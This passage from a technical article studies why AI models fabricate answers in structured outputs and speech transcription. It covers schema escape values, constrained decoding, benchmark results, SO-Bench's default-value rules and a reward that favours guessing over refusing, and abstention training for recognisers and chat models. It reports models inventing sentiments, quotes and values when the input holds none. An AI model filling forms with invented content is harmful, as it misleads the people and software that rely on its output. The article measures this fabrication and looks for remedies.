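and no Z is greater than 1. If the ticket did contain a message and the customer's mood really was mixed, the same mask would raise the chance of a correct answer from 6% to 60%. With no message, the correct answer is illegal and its probability falls from 90% to zero. Nguyen and colleagues say that schemas usually meet their condition, because most restrict only the format and leave the answer free. A required enum with no escape value fails it whenever the input holds no answer.

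### Where a form can record an absence

A schema can leave room for an absence in several places, and each gives the receiving program some extra work.

| Design | What the program receives | What it costs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Nullable field | null instead of a value | A check before every use; null gives no reason |
| Escape value in an enum | for example "insufficient_evidence" | It has to keep this value out of counts and averages |
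| Empty array | a list with no items | It can't tell "none" from "unknown" |
| Optional field | no field at all | It can't tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one |
| Status field with a reason | for example "insufficient_data" and a sentence | It has to read the status before anything else |
| No function call | ordinary text | It needs a second route for replies that aren't calls |

The empty array is risky in a medical form. An empty list of allergies normally means that the patient has none, but the recording may never mention allergies. If the list itself is nullable, the model can return an empty list when the patient says "none" and null when allergies never come up.

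A status field can contradict the rest of the form, for instance when the status is "insufficient_data" but the mood is "positive". The developer can prevent this by allowing two versions of the form. One has a status of "found" and the content fields, and the other has a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The second version has no mood field, so a model that declines doesn't have to invent a mood.

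The status field should come first, so that the model decides whether there is anything to report before it writes any content. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, says that fields come out in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's guide for Claude, also called *Structured outputs*, says that required fields come out before optional ones, so an optional status field could end up after the content.

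### What the providers advise

OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants an optional one has to let it take null. The guide's example is a temperature unit that may be text or null, with an enum listing only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, an enum has to list every legal value, so a standard validator would reject null there. Adding null to the list is safer.

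OpenAI also warns that when the input has nothing to do with the schema, the model will still try to follow it and may hallucinate. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence instead. This can work for text and lists, but a number or enum field can't hold a sentence. The service returns refusals in a separate field, but OpenAI describes that field as being for safety refusals, and an empty support ticket is not a safety problem.

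In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes following much the same advice. The developer told GPT-5.2 to leave all fields of an invoice at their default values if it could extract nothing meaningful, but when given empty input, the model still filled the invoice with made-up values. The developer saw this on OpenAI's test page and couldn't reproduce it by calling the model directly, so the report is weak evidence about the model itself.

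Anthropic allows optional fields but limits their number. One request can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 that accept more than one type, such as text or null, because both kinds make the grammar much larger. Its guide advises making parameters required where possible, which saves computation. But a form with 40 separately nullable fields exceeds the second limit, and a developer in a hurry might fix this by removing the nulls.

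There are better ways to shrink such a form. By the guide's definitions, an escape value in an enum doesn't count towards either limit, and a group of fields that can be null as a whole counts only once. For example, all the payment details on an invoice could form one nullable group, although the model could then no longer mark just one of them as missing.

### One question in three formats

To find out how much the format matters, Usman gave 13 models questions that the input could not answer. The main set, published in July 2026, has 40 social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Each model had to describe the public reaction in three formats:

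- two to four sentences of prose
- a schema with an escape in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- a schema with required fields and no escape, including a sentiment enum, a list with a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

Any concrete statement about what people were saying is a fabrication, because the model was given none of it. A short program could therefore score the forms. A language model judged the prose, and a second one gave the same verdict 93% of the time, though agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.61).

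The prompt included the schema, but nothing forced the models to follow it. The table gives the percentage of answers with fabricated content. Each cell covers 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 for each of the two schemas. The first nine models, from Qwen3.5 0.8B to Gemma 4 26B, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape | Required fields |
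|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

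GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly, and for this model adding the escape value solved the problem completely.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but the evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.5, with some support from Gemma 4 e4B. Most of the other models' results don't show this effect. The open-weight models already fabricated in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, so required fields could add little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented slightly less in a form than in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing when fields were required, because it refused to fill in the form.

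The escape value results are more worrying for anyone who uses a small model. All nine open-weight models fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials even though the schema included an escape value. It clearly helped only Gemma 4 26B, and Gemma 4 e4B fabricated more often with it than when answering in prose. Developers should therefore test whether a model uses an escape value before relying on one.

### When software enforces the schema

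A model given a schema only in the prompt can still violate it, so Usman repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. When fields were required and the grammar had no escape value, each model fabricated values in 98% to 100% of its 40 trials. When the grammar included an escape value, all five fabricated values in every trial.

The models used the escape value, "insufficient_evidence", 12 times, but only for the level of controversy. In a typical form, the model gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then gave the controversy as "insufficient_evidence".

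Usman argues that the models noticed the escape value and declined to use it where that would mean giving up an answer. The counts also fit a simpler explanation. Masking rules out prose but leaves the other legal values, so an escape value that starts with a low probability can still lose to "positive", as it lost to "mixed" in the earlier example. Sentiment fields in training data probably almost always contain a sentiment rather than an escape value.

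If that is right, a developer with access to the scores could add a constant to the escape value's score, as Borodin and colleagues did with Whisper's end-of-transcript token. Usman didn't try this. It would presumably also blank some fields that have a real answer, so it would need the same test for false silence.

Usman added a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to state when there was no reaction data. This cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but with required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models still fabricated every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to zero because it returned null in every field, and Opus continued to avoid fabricating.

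This test had only ten trials per model. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction might have had a modest effect that the test missed. The result for GPT-5.5 is still a good reason not to rely on a prompt to make up for a missing escape value.

### Enums, text fields and broken forms

Usman's second set has 20 support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words there is only a note that the call audio was not transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in no prose answers, no forms with an escape value and all 20 forms with required fields. The rate depended heavily on the type of field:

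| Required field | Type | GPT-5.5's fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote in the quote field that no quote was available. The mood enum had no equivalent value, so the model picked a mood, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. That might be a sensible guess, but in the form it looks like something the model read in the customer's message.

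Null is better for text fields too, even though a model can decline in words there. If a website prints the quote field in quotation marks, visitors will see a customer apparently saying "no quote available". To prevent this, the program would have to recognise every wording that a model might use.

The three Claude models didn't fabricate on any of these tickets, in any format. When fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON with its own structure, including a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That still breaks the requested schema, but a program can parse it, record the reason and continue.

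On the social-media posts, Haiku refused in all 40 trials with required fields and Opus in 39 of 53. These refusals are correct, but software that expects a form will treat them as failures. GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination in the experiment that produced no fabrication and no broken forms.

Constrained decoding would also prevent the prose refusals that kept Haiku's rate at zero. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema but, like OpenAI, describes this for safety refusals. Usman didn't test Claude with an enforced schema. A team that turns on enforcement to stop parsing errors should therefore check that it isn't getting invented answers instead.

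Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's, so a low rate of invention on one kind of form is poor evidence of a low rate on another. The ticket form asked for a customer's exact words, which may have made it more obvious that an invented answer would be false.

All four commercial models filled in every required field correctly on 20 tickets that did include the transcript, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. But the control offered no escape value, so it doesn't measure how often models decline when they could answer in the design that worked best, which a developer would want to know before adopting it.

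### How far these results carry

*PhantomFill* is a study by one researcher that used English text and two kinds of input. The inputs came from templates, so the usual 95% confidence interval for 40 fabrications out of 40 (91% to 100%) is probably too narrow.

Usman reached the commercial models through coding tools, which may add their own instructions. Usman argues that hidden instructions would only weaken the effect, but an instruction to complete tasks without asking questions, or to follow formats exactly, could just as well have made GPT-5.5 more willing to fill the fields.

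Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, and Anthropic's guide lists Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. The results varied so much among the three Claude models that they are weak evidence about the next versions. The rates need measuring again for each new model, which takes little work because the scoring is a few lines of code.

The inputs are also unusually easy to screen. A program can detect that a post has no replies, or that a ticket has no transcript, and return null without running the model. A ticket that has a message but doesn't mention the delivery date is harder to screen, because detecting the missing date requires reading the message. Usman's experiment doesn't cover such partly answerable forms.

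### Valid forms with wrong values

Real documents usually answer some of the questions and not others. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested extraction from 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, CVs and company accounts, for which people had filled in the correct values by hand. Their scoring distinguishes a field that holds null from one that is absent:

- If the correct entry is null and the model gives a value, the error is a hallucination.
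- If the document contains a value and the model leaves the field out, the error is an omission.

These two errors correspond to fabrication and false silence for a single field. The published scores combine them with other errors, so the study doesn't give a rate for either.

A provider's schema mode can reduce the number of usable forms. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each processed the same 35 documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of the 210 outputs (51%) were valid, compared with 77 (37%) when the models used the providers' schema modes.

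Nearly all of that drop came from the CV schema, which all three providers rejected, so valid CV outputs fell from 26 to zero. Valid outputs for the other documents fell from 81 to 77. The longest schema, with 369 fields for company accounts, produced no valid output in either mode. A very large form may need to be split before null values become relevant.

The effect on correct fields went both ways. These are two of the larger changes:

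| Model and document type | Correct fields, schema in prompt | Correct fields, schema mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, loan agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2, research papers | 6.2% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.2 had a lot of room to improve because, without the schema mode, it had produced valid JSON for only one of the six papers, and every field of an invalid output counts as wrong. GPT-5's loss is harder to explain. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a complex grammar may leave a model less capacity for reading the document. They add that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a field or write null when it has trouble, whereas the grammar forces it to produce every required field.

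This can be consistent with the proof that masking does no harm, because the proof assumes an unchanged prompt and a provider's schema mode can change the prompt. Anthropic, for example, adds instructions about the format. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt the same for eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding. They tested only mathematics and word puzzles that had answers, so their results don't show what happens to a field that should stay empty.

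*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct forms on a larger scale. The researchers gave 21 models the text of encyclopedia articles, scanned documents and meetings, and compared each value in the returned JSON with the right one. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.97% of the articles, but it got 82.5% of the values right and the whole form right for 48.6% of the articles.

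The highest share of values any model got right was 83.0% for articles, 67.2% for scanned documents and 23.7% for meetings. The meeting figure understates accuracy because the scoring requires an exact match and the same order of items in every list. A model that wrote "United States" where the answer was "American" got no credit. Other errors were factual. When a meeting gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, one model wrote 25 to 35.

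Singh and colleagues also tested enforcement of the schema, using three models on the meeting transcripts:

| Model | Valid forms, prompt only | Valid forms, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

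The share of correct values moved in the same direction as the share of valid forms. Since values in an invalid form count as wrong, dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid forms gives a rough accuracy for the valid forms alone. This accuracy is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with or without enforcement, and it changes by less than one percentage point for the other two models. Enforcement affected how often the form was usable but had almost no effect on the accuracy of the values in it.

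### Defaults that look like answers

A benchmark can make fabrication worse if its answer key contains invented values. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a test from Apple, asked models to fill in forms from about 1,800 images, including screenshots, charts and photographs. Their prompt explains what to enter in a required field when the image doesn't show the information:

| Type of field | Value to enter, unless the schema gives its own default |
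|---|---|
| Enum | the first value on the list |
| Number | 0 |
| Yes or no | false |
| Date | 1 January 1970 |
| Text | the character # |

A program can recognise some of these as placeholders and treat "#" or a receipt dated 1970 as missing. But suppose a photograph cuts off the bottom of a receipt, and the form requires a payment method, which must be "cash", "card" or "voucher". By these rules the model should answer "cash". If the form also asks for the tip and whether the customer received a refund, the model should answer 0 and false. Nobody who reads the finished form can tell that the photograph showed none of this information.

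The prompt also tells models never to hallucinate values, and Feng and colleagues evidently meant the defaults to keep every form valid. But they used the same rules to produce the answer key, so the test marks a model wrong for returning null for the torn receipt and right for entering "cash", which *PhantomFill* counts as fabrication.

Optional fields have a different problem. The scoring checks whether each value in the answer key appears in the model's form, but it doesn't penalize extra fields. If the answer key leaves out an optional phone number, a model can invent one without losing a point. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

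The same incentives carried over into training. Feng and colleagues built 114,000 training examples with nearly the same procedure, and also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward. The reward was

−0.1 for invalid JSON, and α × (share of fields matched)² otherwise

where α is 1 if the form follows the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. A refusal in prose scores −0.1. A valid form in which every value is wrong scores 0, and one lucky guess brings it above that. A model trained on this reward alone would therefore do better to guess than to refuse, however little the image shows.

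*SO-Bench* also compared prompting with the providers' schema modes, on about 1,200 images. All six models matched fewer fields in schema mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. If only the ordinary prompt included the list of defaults, some of the difference could come from schema-mode outputs using different placeholders from the answer key.

Anthropic's advice about large schemas carries a similar risk. In its guide, Anthropic suggests that if an optional parameter always has a reasonable default, the developer can make it required and have Claude fill in the default. This is harmless for a setting such as the number of search results per page. But for a fact about a person, such as the number of previous operations, a default of 0 would state that the person has had none, so the form should allow null instead.

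### Calling no function

Models can also call functions, which are programs that run at a model's request, such as a flight search. The arguments of a call follow a schema, so everything above about required fields applies to them. But the model normally chooses between making a call and replying in ordinary text before it writes any arguments, so it can decline in text without filling in any required fields.

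Anthropic's guide includes a flight search with two required arguments, a destination and a date. Suppose a user asks for help with a trip to Paris and doesn't give a date. The schema accepts only a real date, so the model would have to invent one to call the function. It can instead ask the user when they want to travel. Allowing a null date would also avoid an invented one, but the search program would then need to handle a search without a date.

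Developers can often remove the option of not calling a function by requiring the model to call one. Like a model with a required enum, it will then call the closest function even if none fits. One remedy is to add a function that only records a reason, which works as an escape value. As with other escape values, the developer has to check that the model uses it.

To test this, a developer can count how often the model calls a function when none can serve the request (fabrication) and how often it replies only in text when the request needs a function (false silence).

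Feng and colleagues found that models that filled in more fields correctly also tended to score higher on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of function calls (correlation 0.79). A model could still score well overall on such a test while calling functions too readily. The harm depends on what the function does. An unnecessary weather lookup wastes a second, but an unnecessary cancellation of a booking could leave the user without a flight.

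## Training a recogniser to output nothing

Like an escape value in a form, the end token in a speech recogniser helps only if training has made the model likely to choose it. The direct way to make it likelier is to train the model on recordings without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. Barański and colleagues list this among the known remedies for fabrication, whether the developer retrains the whole model or only selected attention heads. It makes recognisers output less text, but used alone it also tends to make them omit real speech.

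### Where the loss falls

During training, the recogniser gives a probability to each token of the correct transcript, and the loss adds up −ln p over those tokens. A forty-token sentence contributes forty-one terms, counting the end token. A blank clip contributes one:

loss = −ln P(end token at the first text position)

If the model gives the end token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. At 90% it is 0.1, so training pushes the probability up.

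The program supplies the language and task tokens, so developers usually mask them, which means leaving them out of the loss. Whisper also uses its end token as padding, to make the transcripts in a batch the same length. Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* that a developer who masks the padding has to leave one end token unmasked. Otherwise a blank clip has no target, and training on it has no effect.

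Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch gives blank clips too little weight. Borodin and colleagues calculate that if half the clips are blank and the rest have about forty tokens each, the blank ones supply only about 2% of the loss. In their test, 400 training steps raised the end token's probability when the input was noise only from roughly 0.07% to 0.17%. Averaging within each clip and then across clips fixed the problem.

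Several developers already train on empty targets. Vesterbacka and colleagues, at the National Library of Sweden, retrained Whisper on more than 50,000 hours of Swedish. Their data preparation would have removed every clip without speech, so they put back 100 hours of such clips, about 0.2% of the total. Their best model had a word error rate (WER) 47% lower on average than whisper-large-v3, but they don't report a fabrication rate, so the effect of those clips on fabrication is unknown. According to Zolkepli, NVIDIA also added non-speech audio when it trained Canary-1B-v2.

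### How the reluctance spreads to speech

Suppose a share p of the training clips are blank. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learnt its training data perfectly judges a new clip by adding two terms:

ln(odds that the clip is blank) = ln(P(audio | blank) ÷ P(audio | speech)) + ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Only the first term depends on the clip. Suppose a mumbled remark makes a sound that is three times as likely in a clip with speech as in a blank one. If half the training clips were blank, the odds are 3 to 1 that somebody spoke. If 77% were blank, the second term favours silence by 3.3 to 1, which slightly outweighs the evidence, so the model returns nothing.

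Real models follow this rule loosely. Borodin and colleagues retrained Whisper's end-token row with seven different shares of non-speech, from 10% to 90%, and measured the abstain margin for each. The margin rose with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) in all six model sizes. The average slope was 1.29, compared with 1 under the rule, and it ranged from 0.80 to 1.89 between sizes. At the average slope, going from 50% to 90% blank clips adds about 2.8 to the margin. Adding blank clips therefore works partly like adding a constant to the end token's score, and has the same drawback. The model still transcribes clear speech, because the evidence for it is strong, but faint, short or unfamiliar speech is lost first.

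Zolkepli argues that this had already happened in the quieter Malay version of Whisper, which Mesolitica trained partly on non-speech audio. The test uses 6,267 clips, in 83 languages, of a synthetic voice actually saying phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". Phrase recovery is the share of clips for which the model wrote the phrase.

| Model | Wrote words over non-speech sound | Phrase recovery |
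|---|---|---|
| whisper-large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| whisper-large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The Malay version of turbo rarely fabricates here, but it misses most of the phrases. When Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone before and after each phrase, the share that the Malay model recovered fell further, to 35.4%, while whisper-large-v3's share barely changed (68.5%). This is what one would expect from a model that tends to output nothing whether or not there is speech.

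The other Malay version makes the case less clear, because it recovered even fewer phrases yet still wrote words for three quarters of the non-speech clips. Specialising in Malay probably caused much of the loss in both models, since the test covers 83 languages. Zolkepli also ran the controlled experiment needed to separate the two causes.

### Turning invented phrases into real speech

Blank clips teach a recogniser that "thank you for watching" is wrong over music. They can't teach it when the phrase is right, and ordinary speech collections contain few examples. Zolkepli's remedy is to take the kind of phrase list that others use as a filter and turn it into training speech:

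1. Merge four public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. About three quarters come from the phrases that Barański and colleagues collected by running Whisper on recordings without speech.
2. Drop the entries that appeared only once, about 90% of the total. Most of these were long, garbled fragments. This leaves 3,882 phrases, typically two words long.
3. Have text-to-speech systems say each phrase. One system used almost the same voice for everything in 33 of its 74 languages, so Zolkepli added more voices in 26 languages. Otherwise the recogniser might have learnt one speaker's way of saying the phrase.
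4. Run whisper-large-v3 on each clip, and keep the clip only if the phrase comes back and the length is plausible. Nine languages dropped out because Whisper transcribes them too poorly to judge.

This produced 22,845 clips for training as well as the 6,267 for testing. The complete training set looked like this:

| Training audio | Clips | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech sound, music and silence | 24,212 | empty |
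| Real recordings that had made a model fail | 3,656 | empty |
| Ordinary speech, weighted towards Malay | 5,801 | the transcript |
| Repeated words or phrases | 2,514 | the exact number of repeats |
| Synthetic speech of invented phrases | 22,845 | the phrase |

Zolkepli retrained whisper-large-v3 twice with each of 33 combinations of settings, once on the full training mixture and once without the synthetic phrases. Blank clips made up 47% of the full mixture and 77% of the reduced one. Each run lasted 1,000 steps of 16 clips.

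### The 33 pairs

Adding the phrases reduced fabrication on real voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and improved phrase recovery in 32. Fabrication fell by a median of 11.8 percentage points and recovery rose by a median of 18.6. In the other two pairs, the model trained without the phrases fabricated less, but that training had nearly muted it. One of those models output words for only 7.1% of the voice-free clips, but it recovered only 29.2% of the phrases, and its WER on English audiobooks was 11.3%, more than three times the original model's.

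The drop in fabrication is the more surprising result. In 1,000 steps, a model trained on the full mixture received about 7,600 blank clips, compared with 12,300 for one trained on the reduced mixture. Fewer blanks should have made it more likely to output text, but it usually output less over noise. The added speech must have improved its ability to tell speech from noise.

It is uncertain whether the phrases themselves did this, because the experiment has no control run with the same number of other sentences in the same synthetic voices. The reduced mixture held little speech, and most of the added clips were in languages other than English, so more speech of any kind might have helped about as much. The control would be easy to run and would show whether anyone needs to collect the phrases.

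The next table shows the checkpoint Zolkepli considers best, its counterpart trained without the phrases, and a smaller version trained with them. Rank, explained below, sets the size of the change to the model. The last column gives the average character error rate over 58 languages.

| Model | Wrote words over voice-free recordings | Phrase recovery | English WER | Error, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
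| whisper-large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Best checkpoint, rank 64 | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
| Its twin without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Rank 16, with the phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 0.385 |

The best checkpoint also cut fabrication on pure silence from 61.9% to 2.4%. Its English WER rose by 0.6 points, to just over the 4.0% that Zolkepli elsewhere treats as the limit for a usable model. The rank-16 version fabricates more but leaves English WER unchanged, so it may suit a developer who can't give up any accuracy.

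All 66 retrained models did worse than the original across the 58 languages, with average errors of 0.381 or higher. This decline barely showed in the English test. A few languages that Whisper can hardly transcribe, such as Amharic, strongly affect the average, so the damage to a typical language could be larger or smaller than the average indicates.

The 99.9% in the first row is so high because Zolkepli chose recordings on which Whisper wrote words although the Silero detector found no speech. A Silero gate would therefore have kept all of them from the recogniser, while the best checkpoint still wrote words for almost half. So the result doesn't support replacing a detector with retraining. Retraining is useful where the serving software has no detector, and perhaps for noise that a detector lets through, though the study doesn't test the two together.

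Many of the 3,656 training clips may also have paired speech with an empty transcript, unless they came from outside the pool. The search for failures produced 4,689 recordings and the test uses 4,421 of them, which leaves only 268 for training. Most of the other recordings in the pool are earnings calls, which contain speech. Pairing speech with empty transcripts would make the model more likely to drop speech with both mixtures, and more so with the reduced one.

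The silence test has only 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single failure, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. In the recovery tests, the training and test phrases came from the same list and the same synthetic voices, so a model could score better by learning how those voices sound. It could also score better by improving at guessing the language of a two-word clip, since Whisper was given the language in the quality check but not in the test. The study has one author, each setting ran with one random seed, and the best of 66 checkpoints was picked using the same tests that produced its scores. A replication by another team with recorded human voices would be more informative than further runs of the same kind.

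### Why the lower loss belonged to the worse models

A developer who watched only the training loss would have picked the wrong mixture. Sixty of the 66 runs used small adapters. Of the 30 adapters trained without the phrases, 28 ended with a lower loss than every adapter trained with them. The median final loss was 0.322 without the phrases and 0.621 with them.

The gap follows from the share of blank clips, because an empty target is easy to predict. Suppose two models are equally good, with a loss of 0.1 on a blank clip and 1.0 on a clip with speech, and each clip counts equally. The average loss is

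- 0.77 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 1.0 = 0.31 on the reduced mixture
- 0.47 × 0.1 + 0.53 × 1.0 = 0.58 on the full mixture

These invented models differ only in the clips used to score them, but the gap between them is about as large as the real one. Reporting the loss separately for blank clips and speech would avoid the problem. English WER didn't help choose between the mixtures either, because the median difference between the pairs was zero.

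### Which weights to retrain

An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to selected matrices. In the method used here, called LoRA, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The rank is the width of B, and a higher rank allows a more complex correction. Each block of Whisper has an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. Zolkepli compared adapters on the attention part alone with adapters on both.

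With the phrases in the training data, adapting both parts led to less fabrication than adapting attention alone in all 15 comparisons at equal rank and learning rate, by a median of 13.3 points. Models with attention-only adapters output words for 76% to 91% of the voice-free recordings. Adapter size doesn't explain the difference, because a model with a 14.4-million-weight adapter on both parts output words for 69.5% of these recordings, compared with 89.6% for one with a 62.9-million-weight attention-only adapter. Adapting both parts had no advantage when the phrases were left out of the training data.

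Borodin and colleagues trained an attention-only adapter with under 0.9 million weights on Whisper small, and within 50 steps the model wrote nothing for any of their 630 non-speech clips. WER on clean speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Zolkepli's conclusion that learning to stop happens in the feed-forward layers is therefore too general. Borodin and colleagues used a smaller model than Zolkepli's, equal numbers of blank and speech clips, and a loss that weighted every clip equally. Feed-forward layers seem to matter under one training recipe but not the other, so a developer should try both.

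### How student models end up with the same fault

Developers often train a new recogniser (the student) on pseudo-labels, which are transcripts that an existing model (the teacher) generated for unlabelled audio. Whisper generated the pseudo-labels used to train Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper. It also generated those in Granary, a collection in 25 languages on which NVIDIA trained Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3.

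Filtering out fabricated transcripts also removes their audio clips, so the student model gets almost no examples with an empty transcript. According to Zolkepli, the student therefore inherits Whisper's tendency to output text for noise. Granary's filter includes lists of fabricated phrases, which supplied 3,028 of the entries in Zolkepli's phrase list.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test a student for the fault. Canary-1B-v2 would be a poor test case because NVIDIA gave it separate non-speech audio. Barański and colleagues found that all the current recognisers they tested invent phrases, and that the distributions of those phrases overlap. That pattern could come from students copying Whisper or from developers all training on internet subtitles. Models can also fabricate without Whisper as a teacher. OWSM v3.1 and the original Canary-1B, which Borodin and colleagues describe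 as unrelated to Whisper, wrote words for 92.7% and 77.5% of the non-speech clips. The lack of training examples with blank transcripts may matter more than anything a student learns from its teacher.

If so, the builder can fix the problem simply by keeping the clip and replacing its transcript with an empty one whenever a filter catches a phrase and a detector finds no speech. Zolkepli would rather fix the teacher model so that it produces the empty transcripts itself. That would help only if the builder's filter didn't discard them as failures.

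### Putting a price on abstention

Empty targets work for blank clips because people can identify those clips in advance. They can't do the same for mumbled sentences, because whether a model should decline to transcribe one depends on how well that model can recognise it. A loss with a reject option lets the model learn when to decline. It adds a "reject" class and applies a fixed penalty each time the model uses it.

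Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer when

1 − p < d

When d is 0.15, the recogniser should answer only if it is more than 85% likely to be right. When d is 1 or more, it should always guess, as should a model whose training never rewards abstaining.

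*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied the idea to summaries, where the training data cause a problem much like that of subtitle credits over music. The study used BBC articles paired with one-sentence summaries. One summary included the amount a research centre had received, £12.8m, which wasn't in the article. Ordinary training rewards a model for guessing such figures, and BART, a standard summariser, wrote £3.5m.

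They let the model put some probability, r, on rejecting the next name or number. If q is the probability of the correct word once rejection is set aside, the loss at that position is

loss = (1 − r) × (−ln q) − α ln(1 − r)

The first part shrinks as r grows, so rejecting relieves the model of a word it can't predict. The second part is the price, and α sets it. For a given q, the loss is lowest at

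r = 1 − α ÷ (−ln q)

or at zero if that is negative. Rejection therefore pays only when q is below e^(−α), which is 37% for α = 1 and 14% for α = 2. If the model can give the true figure no more than 1%, the best r is 78% at the lower price and 57% at the higher one.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 835 names and figures from machine-written summaries, of which people had marked 134 as false inventions:

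| Price of rejecting | Inventions rejected | Factual items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 77.6% | about 15% |
| α = 2 | 68.7% | 6.8% |

Factual items were far more common than invented ones, so with the lower penalty for rejecting, the model rejected about as many factual items (106) as invented ones (104). With the higher penalty, it rejected 48 factual items and 92 invented ones. The rejections don't appear in the finished summaries. The program uses r to lower the scores of doubtful candidates during beam search. An automatic checker judged 34.6% of summaries faithful after ordinary training, 39.1% after training with the reject option, and 43.4% when the program also lowered the scores of doubtful candidates.

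The method treats a word with a high loss as unsupported, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct word can also have a high loss if it is hard to predict. In a speech recogniser, the hard words would often be those spoken by people with strong accents, so the option would need testing for each group of speakers.

### Does abstention training improve the decision?

In a chat model the reject class can be ordinary text, such as "I don't know". One way to teach it is to put that reply in the training answers for questions the model got wrong. Another is reinforcement learning, as in TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Both methods can improve the model's answers as well as its decisions about when to answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects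 separately.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. Ten errors remain among 60 answers, so the selective risk is 17%. A retrained model also abstains on 40 questions, and the original had got 30 of these wrong too, but it has learnt the right answers to four more. Its risk is 6 in 60, or 10%. It looks better at abstaining, although its abstentions were no better chosen. In general, at coverage c:

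risk = r₀ ÷ c − G − ((1 − c) ÷ c) × D

Here r₀ is the original error rate, G is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, and D is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with three filters on the untrained model, always at the same coverage. The table gives averages over three models and three sets of factual questions.

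| Who decides | D |
|---|---|
| Filter on the average log-probability of the answer | 59.5% |
| Filter that asks the model whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Filter on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy is high when ten further answers to the same question disagree in meaning. With a semantic entropy filter, the untrained model was as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL still had lower risk, because its G averaged 5.1 points and an untrained model's G is zero. Earlier work on classifiers had reached a similar conclusion.

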